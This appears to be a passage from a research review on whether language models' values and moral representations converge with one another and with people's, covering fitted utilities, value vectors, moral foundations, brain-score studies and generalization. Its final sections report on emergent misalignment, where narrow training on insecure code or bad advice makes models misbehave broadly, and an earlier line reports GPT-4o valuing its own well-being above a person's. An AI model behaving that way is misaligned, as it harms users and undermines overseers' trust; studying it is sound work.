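$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. The researchers then searched for the means and variances that best reproduced the choices.

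Suppose three outcomes have means of 1, 0 and −0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should pick the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 69% of the time, and the first over the third 93% of the time. If it usually picked the third over the first, its choices would form a cycle, and no set of means could reproduce them. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices are coherent.

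A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. If a model chose at random between each pair of three outcomes, its choices would form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A) a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity with a linear map, and the predictions improved with model size.

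### Whether larger models prefer the same things

The fit gives each model a list of utilities for the same outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues compared these lists by cosine similarity. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence, and it is the most direct evidence that as models grow, they come to share values as well as facts.

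Part of the rise could come from noise. Smaller models answer less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more random error, and error lowers the similarity between any two lists. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the shares of the variation in each list that would reappear in a repeat of the experiment, the measured correlation is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}.$$

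A pair of small models and a pair of large models could both have a true correlation of 0.8 between their utilities but different measured correlations, because the small models answer less consistently. If half of the variation in each small model's utilities is repeatable, their measured correlation is 0.40. If 95% of the variation in each large model's utilities is repeatable, theirs is 0.76. The measured correlation nearly doubles even though the large models' values are no more alike. Researchers could correct for this by fitting each model's utilities twice, from separate halves of its choices, much as they use a noise ceiling to correct brain scores. Noise can't explain the whole result, though, because models with nothing in common would have a correlation near zero however consistently they answered.

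Mazeika and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models converge because they learned from overlapping text. Developers also train their models to be helpful and harmless assistants, often by similar methods, which could also make them converge. One could separate the two causes by comparing the utilities of models before and after assistant training, or of models trained on text from different sources.

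The comparison is also between the models' choices, not their representations. Even if two models each have a direction in their activity that tracks their utilities, they may represent the outcomes differently.

### What forced choices can miss

Other researchers have also found that models' preferences are coherent, but they have not yet tested whether those preferences converge. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome: policies, and saving lives that differed by religion, nationality or animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 102,960 questions about teaching and found that 99.78% of the triples he checked contained no circular preferences, such as preferring A to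 B, B to C and C to A.

A weakness of this method is that the format of the questions can affect the answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts can change when the options are labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments can't be upheld. Mazeika and colleagues partly address this problem by averaging over both orders of the options and several framings. A model that always answers "A" then comes out as indifferent, so this bias hides preferences instead of creating them. But averaging won't remove every effect of wording, and if all models reacted to wording in the same way, their utilities would look more alike.

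A model may rank options coherently without the distances between their utilities being meaningful. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a vase, a payment of $10 should make up for swapping the lamp for the vase. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could summarize them faithfully. These were guesses about a user's preferences, so they don't contradict the results on the models' own choices, but they are a reason to be careful with cosine similarity, which depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order.

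Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the preferences affect what the models do outside the questionnaire. They had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models then judged the results without knowing which was which. They preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a direct request to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could notice it.

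This is good evidence that the fitted utilities don't work like a person's motives, but it concerns only one way a preference could matter. A professional translator may also do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she finds pointless. The quality of the work did fall when Zhou and Ackerman attached a plainly harmful cause to the task. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models, when asked open-ended questions, named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The utilities seem to predict what models say they would choose better than how hard they work for it.

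### A map of 66 values

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, compared the representations themselves. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. For each value, a model produced some responses that supported it and others that opposed it. The difference between the model's average activity in the two cases gives a vector for the value:

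$$v = \bar h_{\text{support}} - \bar h_{\text{oppose}}.$$

The 66 vectors yield 2,145 pairwise similarities, so the researchers could compare models by representational similarity analysis, with values in place of pictures.

Liu and colleagues computed such a table of similarities for Olmo and Qwen models in two sizes each, under two training procedures. The average rank correlation across the 28 pairs of tables was 0.84, but some of those pairs compare a model with itself under the other procedure. Correlations between an Olmo and a Qwen model were still high, ranging from 0.75 to 0.90. Training procedure seems to matter about as much as model family. The tables for the smaller Olmo and Qwen models correlated at 0.90 when both models were trained under the same procedure, while the smaller Olmo model's tables under the two procedures correlated at only 0.82.

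The average similarity between the two families didn't increase with size. It was 0.84 for the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 0.83 for those with 30 to 32 billion. So the study supports shared value representations but not convergence, if convergence means that similarity rises with scale. Most of the rise may happen in smaller models, but two sizes are too few to tell.

All four models are transformers trained largely on human text, so the result is weak evidence about whether a very different architecture would learn the same map. It is also uncertain how much of the agreement concerns values. Responses that support honesty may use similar words to those that support fairness, and any model that registers the words would place the two values close together. The 0.84 would be easier to interpret alongside a baseline that compared only the wording of the responses.

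A second experiment gives a reason to think that the map captures more than wording. Liu and colleagues trained many copies of the models, each on a single value, and measured how this changed the copies' choices in 11,188 situations where two values conflict. Let $a$ be how well the original model follows some other value and $a'$ how well the trained copy does. The effect of the training on that value is

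$$G = \begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a.\end{cases}$$

If training on patience raises a model's kindness score from 0.4 to 0.7, it closes half the gap to a perfect score, so $G$ is 0.5. If the training lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.2, $G$ is −0.5.

The similarity of two value vectors, measured before any of this training, predicted these effects with a rank correlation of 0.45. When Liu and colleagues compared written descriptions of the values instead, the correlation was 0.05. Comparing example responses worked better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as the best methods that used the models' activity. No symmetric measure could exceed 0.89, because training on patience may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects patience.

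This partly answers Landau and Keren's worry that similar activity need not mean similar content, because the similarities affect how a model learns. But the similarities leave much of the pattern unexplained. The prediction is also about a model's own values, so it doesn't show that people who become more patient would change in the same way.

One result from Liu and colleagues bears indirectly on human values. They sorted 266 values into four groups according to one Olmo model's activity, then checked whether values in the same group had similar effects in training. This grouping predicted the effects better than LitmusValues, a taxonomy based on psychological theories of human values, and on average it did so for the Qwen models too. The models may therefore share a way of organizing values that differs somewhat from the one psychologists have proposed for people. But a grouping made from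 a model's activity has an advantage in predicting what models do, and LitmusValues itself did better than a third taxonomy based on the values' descriptions.

### Shared preferences that people may not share

The preferences on which models agree are not always ones that people hold. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives saved in different countries, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country $X$:

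$$U_X(N) = a_X\ln N + b_X.$$

These curves imply how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

Such exchange rates can exaggerate a small bias. If the curves for two countries have the same slope $a$ and are separated by a gap $\Delta b$, one life in the favored country equals $e^{\Delta b/a}$ lives in the other. With a slope of 1, a ratio of ten requires a gap of 2.3, but with a slope of 0.2 it requires a gap of only 0.46. A model whose choices depend only weakly on the number of lives will have extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly favors one country. This weak sensitivity to numbers would still differ from how most people think about rescuing others, but it is not the same as valuing American lives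 at a tenth of Japanese lives.

On other questions, larger models look more human. They discount future money hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more slowly, as people tend to do.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models with people more directly, using dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. It measured how much nine features of the groups affected each model's choices. The GPT-4 models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were fairly close to the human average. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus were far from it, although they were larger and more capable than Claude 3 Haiku. These models are old, but the results show that more capable models within a family don't reliably make more human-like choices.

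When people value different things, a model can't converge on what people value, and researchers also have to choose which people to compare it with. Autenrieth surveyed 23 experts before he questioned GPT-5.1. The model largely shared their views where they agreed, for example that learners should have room to make mistakes. The experts were divided about emotional support, and in a follow-up only one of 17 wanted an AI tutor simply to provide it directly, but GPT-5.1 consistently favored emotional responsiveness.

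### Moral judgment in the scanner

Very few studies compare models with brain activity during moral judgments. Karpov, Cho and colleagues describe their study, *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024), as the first. They used fMRI scans that Koster-Hale and colleagues published in 2013. The participants read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action on a four-point scale. Karpov and colleagues predicted the brain activity from three models and averaged the prediction scores over each model's layers.

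| Model | Parameters | Mean brain score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 333 million | 0.217 | 0.096 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 0.173 | 0.117 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 864 million | 0.271 | 0.094 |

The largest model scored highest, but there were only three models and they also differ in their training, so this can't establish a trend with size. Karpov and colleagues then trained the models further on everyday moral questions, on the scans, or on both. This didn't significantly improve the scores. DeBERTa, for example, scored between 0.237 and 0.273, depending on the training.

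The most important result is that the models predicted responses in visual cortex, which served as a control, at least as well as responses in regions involved in moral reasoning or in working out what others think. If the models shared something specific with human moral judgment, they should have predicted those moral and social regions better. The participants were reading, so visual cortex responded to the text on the screen, and a model can predict such responses from simple features such as sentence length. The scores of around 0.2 are therefore not evidence of shared moral concepts.

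These results are not good evidence against shared concepts either. The models were small even by the standards of 2024, the dataset was small, and scans of this kind are noisy. Some violations in the stories were also intentional and others accidental, and a single brain score can't isolate that contrast. A better test would check whether a model's activity separates intentional from accidental harm, and whether this difference predicts the brain's response to the same contrast when the wording and length of the stories are held fixed.

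Later work is more encouraging but still indirect. *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* compared GPT-2, another small model, with brain responses to sentences about social concepts. The model's activity predicted to some extent how socially desirable a concept was, and the similarities between concepts in the model matched those in several brain areas. The match was clearest around Heschl's gyrus, where the brain processes sound, but extended into the anterior temporal lobe, which helps to represent meaning. A preprint, *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, tested several mid-sized models and concluded that their moral distinctions parallel those in human concepts, behavior and brain activity.

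### Moral foundations inside language models

Researchers can also check, without brain scans, whether a model divides up morality the way psychologists think people do. Most such studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that human moral judgment draws on several innate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later version, liberty. The theory predicts that concerns about individuals, such as care and fairness, form one cluster and concerns about groups, such as loyalty and authority, form another.

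Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for five of these foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each foundation from short scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labeled. In all seven models that had only learned to predict text, each of the five directions separated posts about its foundation from a baseline of ordinary social norms, though in the weakest cases the separation was not much better than guessing. The separation also didn't grow with model size. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had the clearest separation overall, ahead of a Llama model ten times as large.

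These directions correlate with moral topics and also affect models' answers. When Yu and colleagues added one to a model's activity, the model's answers to a moral questionnaire shifted towards the corresponding moral foundation. The shift was roughly proportional to the amount added in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. This is the kind of evidence Landau and Keren ask for, because it shows that later parts of the network use the information.

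Assistant training affected the moral foundations differently across model families. It strengthened care in the smaller Llama model and sanctity in Mistral, but weakened all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. This gives some support to the idea that utilities converge because of the text models learn from, since later training doesn't push every model the same way. But these results concern how clearly a model separates care from other concerns, not how much weight it gives to care.

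*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how six moral foundations relate to one another in three models from a single laboratory. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear classifier for each foundation to tell moral sentences from neutral ones. The average cosine between the classifiers' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If each direction is the sum of a part common to all six and an unrelated part of its own, the common part accounts for about a quarter of its squared length. The models thus represent something general about morality as well as something specific to each foundation.

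The directions did not fall into the two clusters that the theory predicts. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different clusters. However, six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the predicted split had fitted best, it would have had a 10% probability of doing so by chance. As Reblitz-Richardson notes, the test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold.

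*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (Li, Teng and Wang, 2026) reports the results least favorable to convergence. It compares the internal representations of 23 models with about 251,000 moral vectors built from a dataset of human judgments about everyday behavior. The models often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to distinguish typical examples of a category from marginal ones. Neither larger size nor further training removed the problem.

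The apparent conflict with Yu and colleagues may arise because the two studies measure different things. A model might place robbing a neighbor close to helping a neighbor, because they share people and setting, and place helping a stranger further away. Its representations could still include a direction that separates robbing from helping. Researchers who look for that direction will find it, while those who compare the overall arrangement will find mostly topics. Regression and representational similarity analysis differ in the same way in brain research. Both matter for values, because a developer can use a direction that exists, but topic could outweigh moral category if a model extends a moral judgment to the cases nearest overall.

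The training language also affects how models represent morality. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) found that models' representations of morality in English and Chinese are partly shared and partly specific to each language. One would expect this if the concepts come from human text, because moral vocabulary differs between cultures.

### One circuit for morals and manners

People may make moral judgments with a faculty that deals only with morality, or with the same one that judges bad manners and foolish risks. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for this distinction in 14 transformers with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differed by a word or two. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in etiquette, prudence, the quality of someone's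 work or the quality of their evidence, and some involved no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and 227 passed.

In the experiment, the model first completes "Comforting a crying child at the playground is" and then the same sentence with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". During the second run, the researchers replace the output of one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, with its output from the first run. If the model now gives more probability to words like "good" and less to words like "wrong", that head contributes to the judgment.

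Liga and colleagues had already used separate pairs to pick the ten heads in each model with the clearest effect on moral verdicts. To compare those heads fairly, they divided each head's effect by the total over all heads. Suppose the ten heads contribute 3 units out of 10 on a moral pair and 0.6 out of 2 on an etiquette pair. The raw effect is five times larger on the moral pair, but the share is 30% on both, so the heads are no more specialized in morality than in etiquette.

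The ten heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on pairs about other norms (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the phrase ended with "morally", and 0.90 times (0.84 to 0.96) without that word. The heads that produce moral verdicts thus contribute about equally to verdicts on manners, prudence, craft and evidence. They also matter beyond these artificial phrases. On 400 everyday scenarios from another dataset, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions by 37–39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1–3%.

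The models still distinguish between the standards. When completing "is a matter of" after a few examples, every model gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in 81–92% of cases. But this distinction has little influence on the verdict. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction that encodes it weakened the moral preference by 2–11%.

Jenner and colleagues worried that a system might represent only a mixture of harm and social disapproval. When asked, these models can distinguish the two, but they mostly reach both judgments in the same way. Each pair involved a single standard, so the experiment can't show what a model does when standards conflict, such as when being polite requires lying.

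Whether a single evaluation circuit makes the models less human-like depends on how people make moral judgments, which is disputed. The psychologist Elliot Turiel held that morality is a domain of its own. On his account, people regard moral violations as more serious than breaches of convention, and as wrong everywhere, even when an authority permits them. For example, hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas calling out in class would not. Jonathan Haidt, and separately Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, treat moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity for judging conduct. The single circuit is therefore a difference between the models and people if Turiel is right, and a similarity if the others are.

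Brain scans haven't settled the matter. *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation* found that each moral foundation engages general mechanisms of social thought and also has its own pattern of activity. This loosely resembles Liga and colleagues' finding of a common circuit and separate information about the standard at stake. But the scans compared moral foundations with one another rather than with manners or prudence, and they recorded which areas were active, not which ones a judgment depends on. Nobody can swap the activity of one small circuit between two of a person's thoughts, as Liga and colleagues did with their models.

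An answer to the question about people would still concern only how moral judgment is organized. Two people who disagree about stealing the medicine presumably use the same human faculty to judge it, so a model could share that organization and agree with either or neither of them.

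## Do shared representations make values generalize alike?

A system's values depend on its concepts and on how it turns them into choices. Mathematically, a value is a function from representations to evaluations, and many functions fit the same examples, so two systems with identical representations could learn from identical judgments and still disagree about a new case.

### One map, two sets of values

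Suppose two agents, P and Q, represent every situation by two numbers from 0 to 4, one for how much harm someone intended and one for how much harm resulted. People have rated the wrongness of three situations on the same scale.

| Situation | Intended harm | Actual harm | Human rating | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cook serves a good meal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A guest insults her host, who is hurt | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
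| A man poisons his rival, who dies | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A cook unknowingly serves a poisonous mushroom, and a diner dies | 0 | 4 | none | 1 | 3 |
| A woman gives a friend sugar, believing it is poison | 4 | 0 | none | 3 | 1 |
| A driver reading a text message hits a cyclist | 1 | 3 | none | 1.5 | 2.5 |

P gives intention a weight of 3/4 and actual harm a weight of 1/4, while Q does the reverse. Both reproduce the three human ratings exactly, because intended and actual harm are equal in every rated case. They disagree about the other three cases. For example, P treats the cook's accident as a minor wrong, while Q treats it as a serious one. Yet both agents place all six situations at the same points, so neighbor overlap and centered kernel alignment between them would both be 1.

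One more rating would settle the matter. If people rate the cook's accident 1, actual harm must have a weight of 1/4, and only P is right. But a system with a thousand features would need a thousand independent ratings to determine even a simple weighted sum of them.

When several rules fit the ratings, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. One common bias is to choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit. Here that gives both features a weight of 1/2, so the cook and the failed poisoner each get a 2. Two learners with the same map, ratings and bias would agree on every new case.

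The relative scale of the features matters too. If a learner represents intention on an axis twice as long as the one for actual harm, the same bias gives intention an effective weight of 0.8 and actual harm 0.2. The cook then gets 0.8 and the failed poisoner 3.2. So human-like representations can help a system extend values as people do, if the system also represents each feature about as strongly as people do. A brain score could miss a difference in scale, because its regression can rescale the features.

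### Teaching human ratings to an agent

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether more human-like representations make human values easier to learn. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. About 20 people rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality, and others did the same for nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and loyalty. A separate group rated the similarity of the two actions in each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

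The learner was a simple program with a fixed map of the actions. The maps came from 20 language models, mostly small ones that turn a sentence into a vector. Rank correlations between the similarities in these maps and the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions and received a slightly noisy version of its human rating as a reward. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

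To rate a new action, a program of this kind combines the ratings it has already seen:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y.$$

Here $y$ contains the known ratings, $K$ contains the similarities among the rated actions, and $K_*$ contains the similarities between the rated actions and the new ones. Wynn and colleagues argue mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that errors in $K_*$ harm the predictions more than errors in $K$.

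Their results agree. For morality, the average reward on new actions correlated at 0.77 with how human-like the similarities in $K_*$ were, but at only 0.50 with how human-like those in $K$ were. The table gives correlations with the similarity of the whole map. A bad action is one people rated below 50 on the quality in question.

| Quality | Reward while learning | Reward on new actions | Bad choices among new actions |
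|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

More human-like maps therefore helped most with the new actions, where the program had to generalize. The exception was an action's difficulty, which Wynn and colleagues suggest depends too much on the individual to have a common human representation. While learning about morality, programs with more human-like maps made slightly more bad choices (a correlation of 0.14), but these were mostly borderline, and fewer were very bad.

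A human-like map can greatly reduce immoral choices. When choosing among new actions, the program made about 18 immoral choices out of 1,000 with the human similarity ratings as its map, and 438 with a map based only on description length. However, the 20 language models also differ in general quality, so the better ones might have maps that are both more human-like and more useful for any task. To address this, the researchers gradually moved each model's map towards the human one, and performance improved for every model.

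The human similarity ratings may already include some of the moral judgment the program is supposed to learn. Someone who compares stealing a quarter with refusing to pay a taxi driver may call them similar partly because both are wrong. The program is also built to seek whatever reward people provide, so its motive comes from the experiment's design. The experiment shows that human-like representations can make a value easier to teach, but not that a system with such representations will adopt the value by itself.

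Wynn and colleagues also tried the task on nine chat models, which read the earlier actions and rewards as text. The correlations weakened to 0.10 for reward and −0.16 for immoral choices. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice, so human-like representations could do little to reduce that number. These are early results on a small set of actions, and the ratings came from English speakers in the United States. Newer support comes from the 66-value study of 2026, in which similarities in language models' activity partly predicted how training on one value affected others.

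### Learning from a few examples

Another early study suggests that human-like representations are helpful but not essential for learning from little data. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a teacher who describes a new object by comparisons such as "it is closer to the cup than to the shoe". The student places the object on its own map. If the student's map reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of these comparisons, each one carries

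$$C = 1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of usable information, and the number of comparisons the student needs grows in proportion to $1/C$. With 10% of comparisons reversed, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as with a perfect match, and with 30% about 8.4 times as many. At 50% the comparisons are useless. With 90% reversed, the student again needs only 1.9 times as many, because it can learn to assume the opposite of what the comparison seems to mean. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at medium similarity.

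Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, then measured how well each model learned new image categories from 1 to 80 examples. The most and least human-like models both learned better than those in the middle, even after the researchers accounted for each model's accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The most human-like models also performed better on sketches and unusual photographs.

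The theory and the experiment may describe different U-shaped curves, however. In the theory, the lowest point is where a model agrees with people on half of the comparisons. The experiment measures distance from the average similarity of the 491 models, which is the same point only if the average model also agrees with people half the time. Good scores on the left side of the curve could instead come from models that sort pictures in useful but nonhuman ways.

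For values, how fast a model learns matters less than whether it might be relying on features that people don't use. Such a model could learn a set of moral labels from a few examples and look like a fast learner until a case came up where its features and ours led to different judgments.

### The same output from different representations

The experiments so far test what a system can learn from a given representation. Other researchers have worked in the opposite direction and found that systems can behave alike, or fit together, without representing the same information.

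In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested whether model stitching can detect such differences. They made pictures of handwritten digits on colored backgrounds, with one color for each digit. Some networks learned to recognize only the shapes and others only the colors. When a connector joined the early layers of a color network to the late layers of a shape network, the combined network classified the pictures at least as well as the shape network alone.

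The color network might have passed on information about shape without using it, so Smith and colleagues trained and tested the connector on plain patches of color with no digits. The late layers came from a network that had learned digits in shades of gray and recognized 99% of them. The combined network reached 100% accuracy. Even artificial activity made of random noise worked, as long as it formed ten separate clusters.

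This happens because a connector can learn to send each cluster to the place where the second network represents a particular digit. If "red" always goes where "0" belongs, the combined network gives the right answer without detecting a round shape. Similarly, a network that detects whether someone will get caught lying could work with the late layers of one that detects lying, as long as lying and getting caught coincide in the training cases.

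One reply is that the test is at fault. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the failure to the standard method, which does not account for invariances, the changes in an input that leave a network's response unchanged. A shape network responds the same way when color changes, and a color network responds the same way when shape changes, so a test that accounted for invariances could tell them apart.

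*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also gives theoretical support for the other direction, deriving a limit on a stitched network's error from the similarity of the two kernels. Very similar representations therefore restrict how badly one network can do with the other's activity, but good performance after stitching doesn't require similar representations. The limit also assumes that a connector is trained for the task. P and Q could pass this test perfectly too, because a connector could convert one agent's weights into the other's, even though the agents have no reason to use the same weights.

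*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a visual example of two networks that produce the same output with different internal structures. Each is a small network that draws a single image by computing the color at every position. The first drew a skull and had evolved on Picbreeder, a website where the search has no fixed target. The researchers trained the second by the usual method to draw the same skull. Each unit in these networks also produces a pattern over the whole picture, so the researchers could see how each network built the image.

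The evolved network reused a few regular patterns. The trained one had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do the same job in different places, and entangled because changing one thing also changes unrelated ones. For example, changing the hair in a picture of a face might also change the foliage.

If large models are like this, a model could have one mechanism for honesty in medical advice and another for honesty in sales. It might agree with people where its training data are plentiful but fail in cases between those areas, which neither mechanism covers. Kumar and colleagues expect the worst effects in areas people have written little about, such as future moral dilemmas.

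The evidence for this is weak, because a network that draws one skull has no new inputs to generalize to. Kumar and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis in a position paper and describe their setting as a toy domain. Language models have to answer millions of different questions, which may reward sharing mechanisms much more than drawing a skull does. Liga and colleagues found that the same components support judgments about morals and manners, which is some evidence of such sharing.

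### Making a language model less brain-like

If similarity to the brain matters for behavior, removing it should change what a model can do. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove it from BERT, GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from the Moth Radio Hour.

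During further training, one component learned to predict the scans from the model's activity, while the rest of the model was trained to make that component fail and to keep predicting text. A control model was trained the same way, but with the scans shuffled, so its training did not push it to lose any particular information about the brain. The researchers then compared only pairs in which the first model predicted brain activity worse than the control but predicted text about equally well.

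They tested both versions on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Across all models and datasets, the control performed significantly better. The differences within each area of language were not significant on average, and GPT-2 gave weaker results than the other two models. A third version, trained to predict the scans better, beat the control in every setting but did not always beat the original model.

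Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that the brain's language areas respond to grammar and meaning, so erasing whatever predicts their activity also erases information about grammar and meaning. The classifier used in the tests then detects less of that information. The result still shows that the brain score depends partly on information useful for language. It also shows that two models can predict the same text about equally well while one represents much less of what the brain responds to.

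Researchers could use Merlin and Toneva's method to test values, though the original study didn't. They could remove from a model the information that predicts brain activity during moral judgments, then see whether its choices in new dilemmas become less human-like. They would need to compare it with a control model that had lost an equal amount of information about the wording of the stories being judged.

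### Bad conduct that spreads

Training that goes wrong provides dramatic evidence of how language models generalize values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to complete programs with insecure code, and the models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that others have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

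One explanation is that models group vices as people do. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is likely to be untrustworthy in other ways, so a model that learns to write such code may infer what kind of character it is supposed to be. In support of this, Betley and colleagues found that most of the broader misconduct disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. That context implied a different intention, which would also change people's view of the programmer.

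*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces this to a small set of directions in a model's activity. These directions exist before the harmful training, and four unrelated kinds of bad data share them. Ordinary training on bad data produced broad misconduct at a rate of 27.7%, but removing the directions throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had received no such training made up to 45.4% of its behavior misaligned. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also made the broad misconduct worse. A person might reason similarly, since someone who gives bad advice about health, money and sport seems worse than someone who is unreliable about only one of them.

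Li and colleagues dispute that the model takes on a generally bad character. They collected 822 questions from real chatbot users that could be answered harmfully. In each original model, they measured the distance between the activity each question produced and the average activity produced by the harmful training questions. They then trained the models and had another language model score their answers for evil from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get answers with higher evil scores. Before the training, the correlation was only −0.07.

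These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, so the score for any single question would be less predictable. For three of the four kinds of training data, the nearest questions were also more open-ended, which may have left more room for harmful answers. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before the harmful training could predict which questions would later draw misaligned answers.

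Some of what counts as "close" has little to do with ethics. Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples but kept their content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This reduced misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. They also extracted the direction in which each kind of training had shifted a model. In an Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. A person who thought a doctor was malicious for giving bad advice would not usually change their mind if the doctor wrote the same advice as code.

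The two results may be compatible, because different kinds of bad data could use directions at right angles to each other within the same persona subspace. But the trained models gave fewer harmful answers with distance from the training data, while models that Li and colleagues instructed to act evil did not. This means the trained models were not just adopting the same evil character as the instructed ones. Models seem to generalize partly by implied character and partly by the form of the conversation, and only the first resembles how people group vices.

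### Whether the concept survives

Emergent misalignment may also show that a model's choices depend only loosely on its value concepts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers found the direction that corresponds to honesty in a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, then trained the model on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

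Next, they pushed the misaligned model's activity in the honesty direction they had found before the harmful training. Depending on the method, the honesty score rose to 79.4% or 74.6%, above its original level, and misaligned answers fell to 24.2% or 20.8%. The researchers conclude that the harmful training did not rotate the honesty direction. The model apparently still represented honesty in much the same way but acted on it less often.

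We would expect this result if understanding a value and caring about it are separate. But it comes from one model and one concept, and a direction can keep its effect on answers even if finer distinctions within the concept have changed. The partial recovery also suggests that dishonesty was only part of what had gone wrong.

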